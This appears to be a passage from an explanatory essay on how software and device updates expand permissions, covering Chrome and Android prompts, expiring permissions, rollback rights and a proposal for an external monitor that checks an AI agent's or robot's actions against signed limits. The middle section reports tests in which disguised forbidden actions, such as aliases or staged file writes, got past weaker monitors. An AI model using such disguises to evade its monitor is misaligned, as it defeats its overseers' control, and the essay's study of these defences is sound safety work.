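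Chrome doesn't prompt the user about every permission an extension adds. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, which documents the software underlying Chrome, explains that the browser compares warning messages, not the permissions themselves. It shows no prompt for permissions that Google considers fairly harmless or that an earlier permission already implies. It also keeps a record of every permission the user has granted and not revoked, so an extension can drop a permission in one version and regain it in a later one without a prompt.

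Developers can lose users when an update asks for new permissions. Maddock, the developer of one extension, describes losing 50,000 this way. He suspects that most had stopped using the extension and noticed it only when Chrome prompted them. If so, the prompt was useful to them. He also complains that he only wanted to allow pop-up windows, but the permission he had to request also covered location, microphone and camera. Users can't make a good decision when the prompt covers far more access than the developer intends to use.

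A user who declines an extension's new permissions loses the whole extension, including the functions they had before. This is tolerable for a browser add-on but would be unacceptable for a car or a door lock, which should keep working as before while the owner decides. Chrome's optional permissions are a better model, because an extension requests them when it needs them and they never cause Chrome to disable it.

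Android asks users for approval less often because it sorts sensitive permissions into groups, such as contacts or text messages. Once a user has granted an app one permission in a group, later updates can add others from the same group without asking. For example, a security app that reads text messages to find login codes could gain permission to send messages as well.

In *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) found that this was still true of Android 16. They built pairs of simple apps for all nine groups of sensitive permissions. In each test, they installed the first version, granted its permission, and then updated it to a version that added another permission from the same group. Android granted the added permission every time, without a prompt or notice. Users couldn't remove it separately afterwards because the settings menu has one switch for the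 whole group.

Akanji and colleagues also compared successive versions of 2.24 million apps and found that 17% had added a permission within a group they already used. This probably overstates how many users experienced a silent expansion, because some users never grant the first permission. The number of apps doing this each year fell from about 22,000 in 2016 to roughly 500–2,700 in 2022–2024.

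Google groups permissions so that people don't tire of prompts. To test how many notices a more open system would need, Akanji and colleagues ran a program that reported each silently added permission on one phone with 214 apps. It sent 23 notices in 96 days, or about one every four days. That is not many, though one phone isn't much evidence. Each notice only told the user about a permission that Android had already granted.

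A permission list cannot detect an expansion that comes only from a better model. The holiday-booking agent used to finish 36% of its bookings without help and now finishes 82%. Its access to the owner's email and bank card is the same as before, so neither Chrome's method nor Android's would detect a change.

Two simple additions would help. An owner could limit consequences as well as access, for example by letting the agent spend no more than $50 a day without confirmation. That limit would hold however good the model became. Permissions could also expire. Since Android 11, users have been able to grant an app one-time access to the camera, microphone or location, and Google resets sensitive permissions for apps that have gone unused for a few months. If an agent's authority to spend money expired every year, the owner would have to reconsider it with the current model in mind.

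### Authority that needs a signature

*Governable Individuals*, the July 2026 proposal by Qin and colleagues, turns this idea of limiting consequences into a general design for robots that keep learning. The operator first writes a machine-readable document stating what the robot is for, what it may not do, what authority it has and who may update it. A hash of this document serves as the robot's identity, so changes to the model, however large, do not affect the hash.

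A separate program, the monitor, then intercepts every action the model proposes. It works out what the action would read, change or spend, and blocks anything outside the document's limits. A robot that gets better at loading the dishwasher needs no new permission. To give it a new kind of authority or run it on another supplier's model, the operator has to sign a change to the document, which produces a new hash and leaves a public record.

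Qin and colleagues tested the monitor in software with 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, for example by using an alias or writing a file in stages. A monitor that checked only the action's name let through 75% of them. One that checked the text let through 50%, and one that checked the file path let through 25%. One that traced what the action touched let through none. This result is promising, but the test was small. By the rule of three, zero failures in 32 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%, even if the attempts were a random sample of attacks. Real attacks would not be random, because attackers would search for weak points.

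They also tried teaching models the limits instead. Three small models became more cautious in general but didn't reliably learn the specific rule. Two leading models behaved reasonably whether or not they had been taught the rule, so their good behaviour came from earlier training, not from the operator's teaching. These results support keeping the limits outside the model.

Qin and colleagues disclose that they built AEROS, the research system that is their main example, and ask readers to weigh it accordingly. The monitor that stopped all 32 attempts is not part of AEROS. The researchers know of no demonstration that covers a single robot's whole working life under such a scheme.

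The main unsolved problem is how the monitor can judge an action's effects correctly. This is manageable for a payment, which has an amount and a recipient, but much harder in a kitchen. Putting a pan on a hob is harmless if the hob is off, and opening a cupboard is harmless unless it contains bleach and a toddler is nearby. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet do this for unrestricted actions, and that doing so for arbitrary computer programs is impossible in general. They suggest limiting the robot to types of action whose effects the monitor can trace, which would also make the robot less useful.

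It also matters who holds the signing key, which the proposal gives to the operator. If the operator is the maker, as with most household products, the maker would be signing its own expansions, and the owner would get a record of them but no veto. Signing would count as the owner's fresh consent only if the owner held the key. Even then, owners might sign without thinking if the robot prompted them too often, so Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter procedure for routine changes within limits agreed in advance.

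### Refusing an update and going back

Owners can safely refuse a new function only if they still get security fixes, so a real right to decline depends on separating the two. EU law will require this separation for many products where feasible. The right also has to last. An owner has only postponed the function if the device asks again every week or the next update installs it anyway.

Makers object that they can't support every combination of optional functions. If each owner can accept or refuse ten of them, the device has 1,024 possible versions, and a fault may appear in only one. Supporting older versions also takes more work. After its failure in 2024, CrowdStrike had to prepare its repair for every Windows version of Falcon from 7.11 onwards.

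A maker can avoid much of this cost by sending everyone the same code and leaving the new function switched off for owners who decline it. It then has only one version to patch, though it must still test that the device works with the function off. But the maker can switch the function on remotely, so these owners have to trust it not to.

This solution doesn't work for a new AI model, which affects everything the device does. To let owners refuse it, the company would have to keep the old model running and secure, perhaps for only a few people. After a fixed period, it could retire the old model and instead offer limits on the device's spending and on other consequences of its actions.

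Rolling back an update helps when an owner discovers a problem only after installation. According to The Drive, rolling back Jeep's faulty update cured the fault and was safe because the update hadn't fixed anything critical. If the same package had also closed a security hole, owners would have had to choose between a car that might lose power and one that was easier to hack. To spare owners that choice, makers would have to keep the older functions available with current security fixes.

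A rollback can't recover money that an agent has spent or recordings that a speaker has sent. It can also be dangerous, because a driver who has let the car stop at red lights for six months may brake too late when the function disappears. A maker should therefore announce a removal as clearly as an addition.

Refusing an update or rolling it back mainly protects owners who know what has changed and have time to think about it. These options do little for a pedestrian or a visitor, who has to rely on the maker's testing, limits built into the device, and the authorities.

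| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Frequent, visible faults | Rare harms, slow overreliance, untested conditions and changes sent by an unstaged route |
| Asking about new permissions | Updates that need new data, sensors or controls | A better model with the same permissions, and additions within a group already granted |
| Expiring permissions | Old permissions that no longer suit the device | Harm before the expiry date, and owners who renew without thinking |
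| Limits on effects, with a signature to widen them | Actions outside the agreed limits, whichever model proposes them | Harm within the limits, effects the monitor misjudges and careless signing |
| Separate security fixes | Pressure to accept a function in order to stay secure | Faults in the function itself |
| A lasting right to decline | Functions the owner doesn't want | Functions the owner misunderstands, and risks to bystanders |
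| Return to the old version | Problems that appear after installation | Harm already done, and habits the owner has formed |
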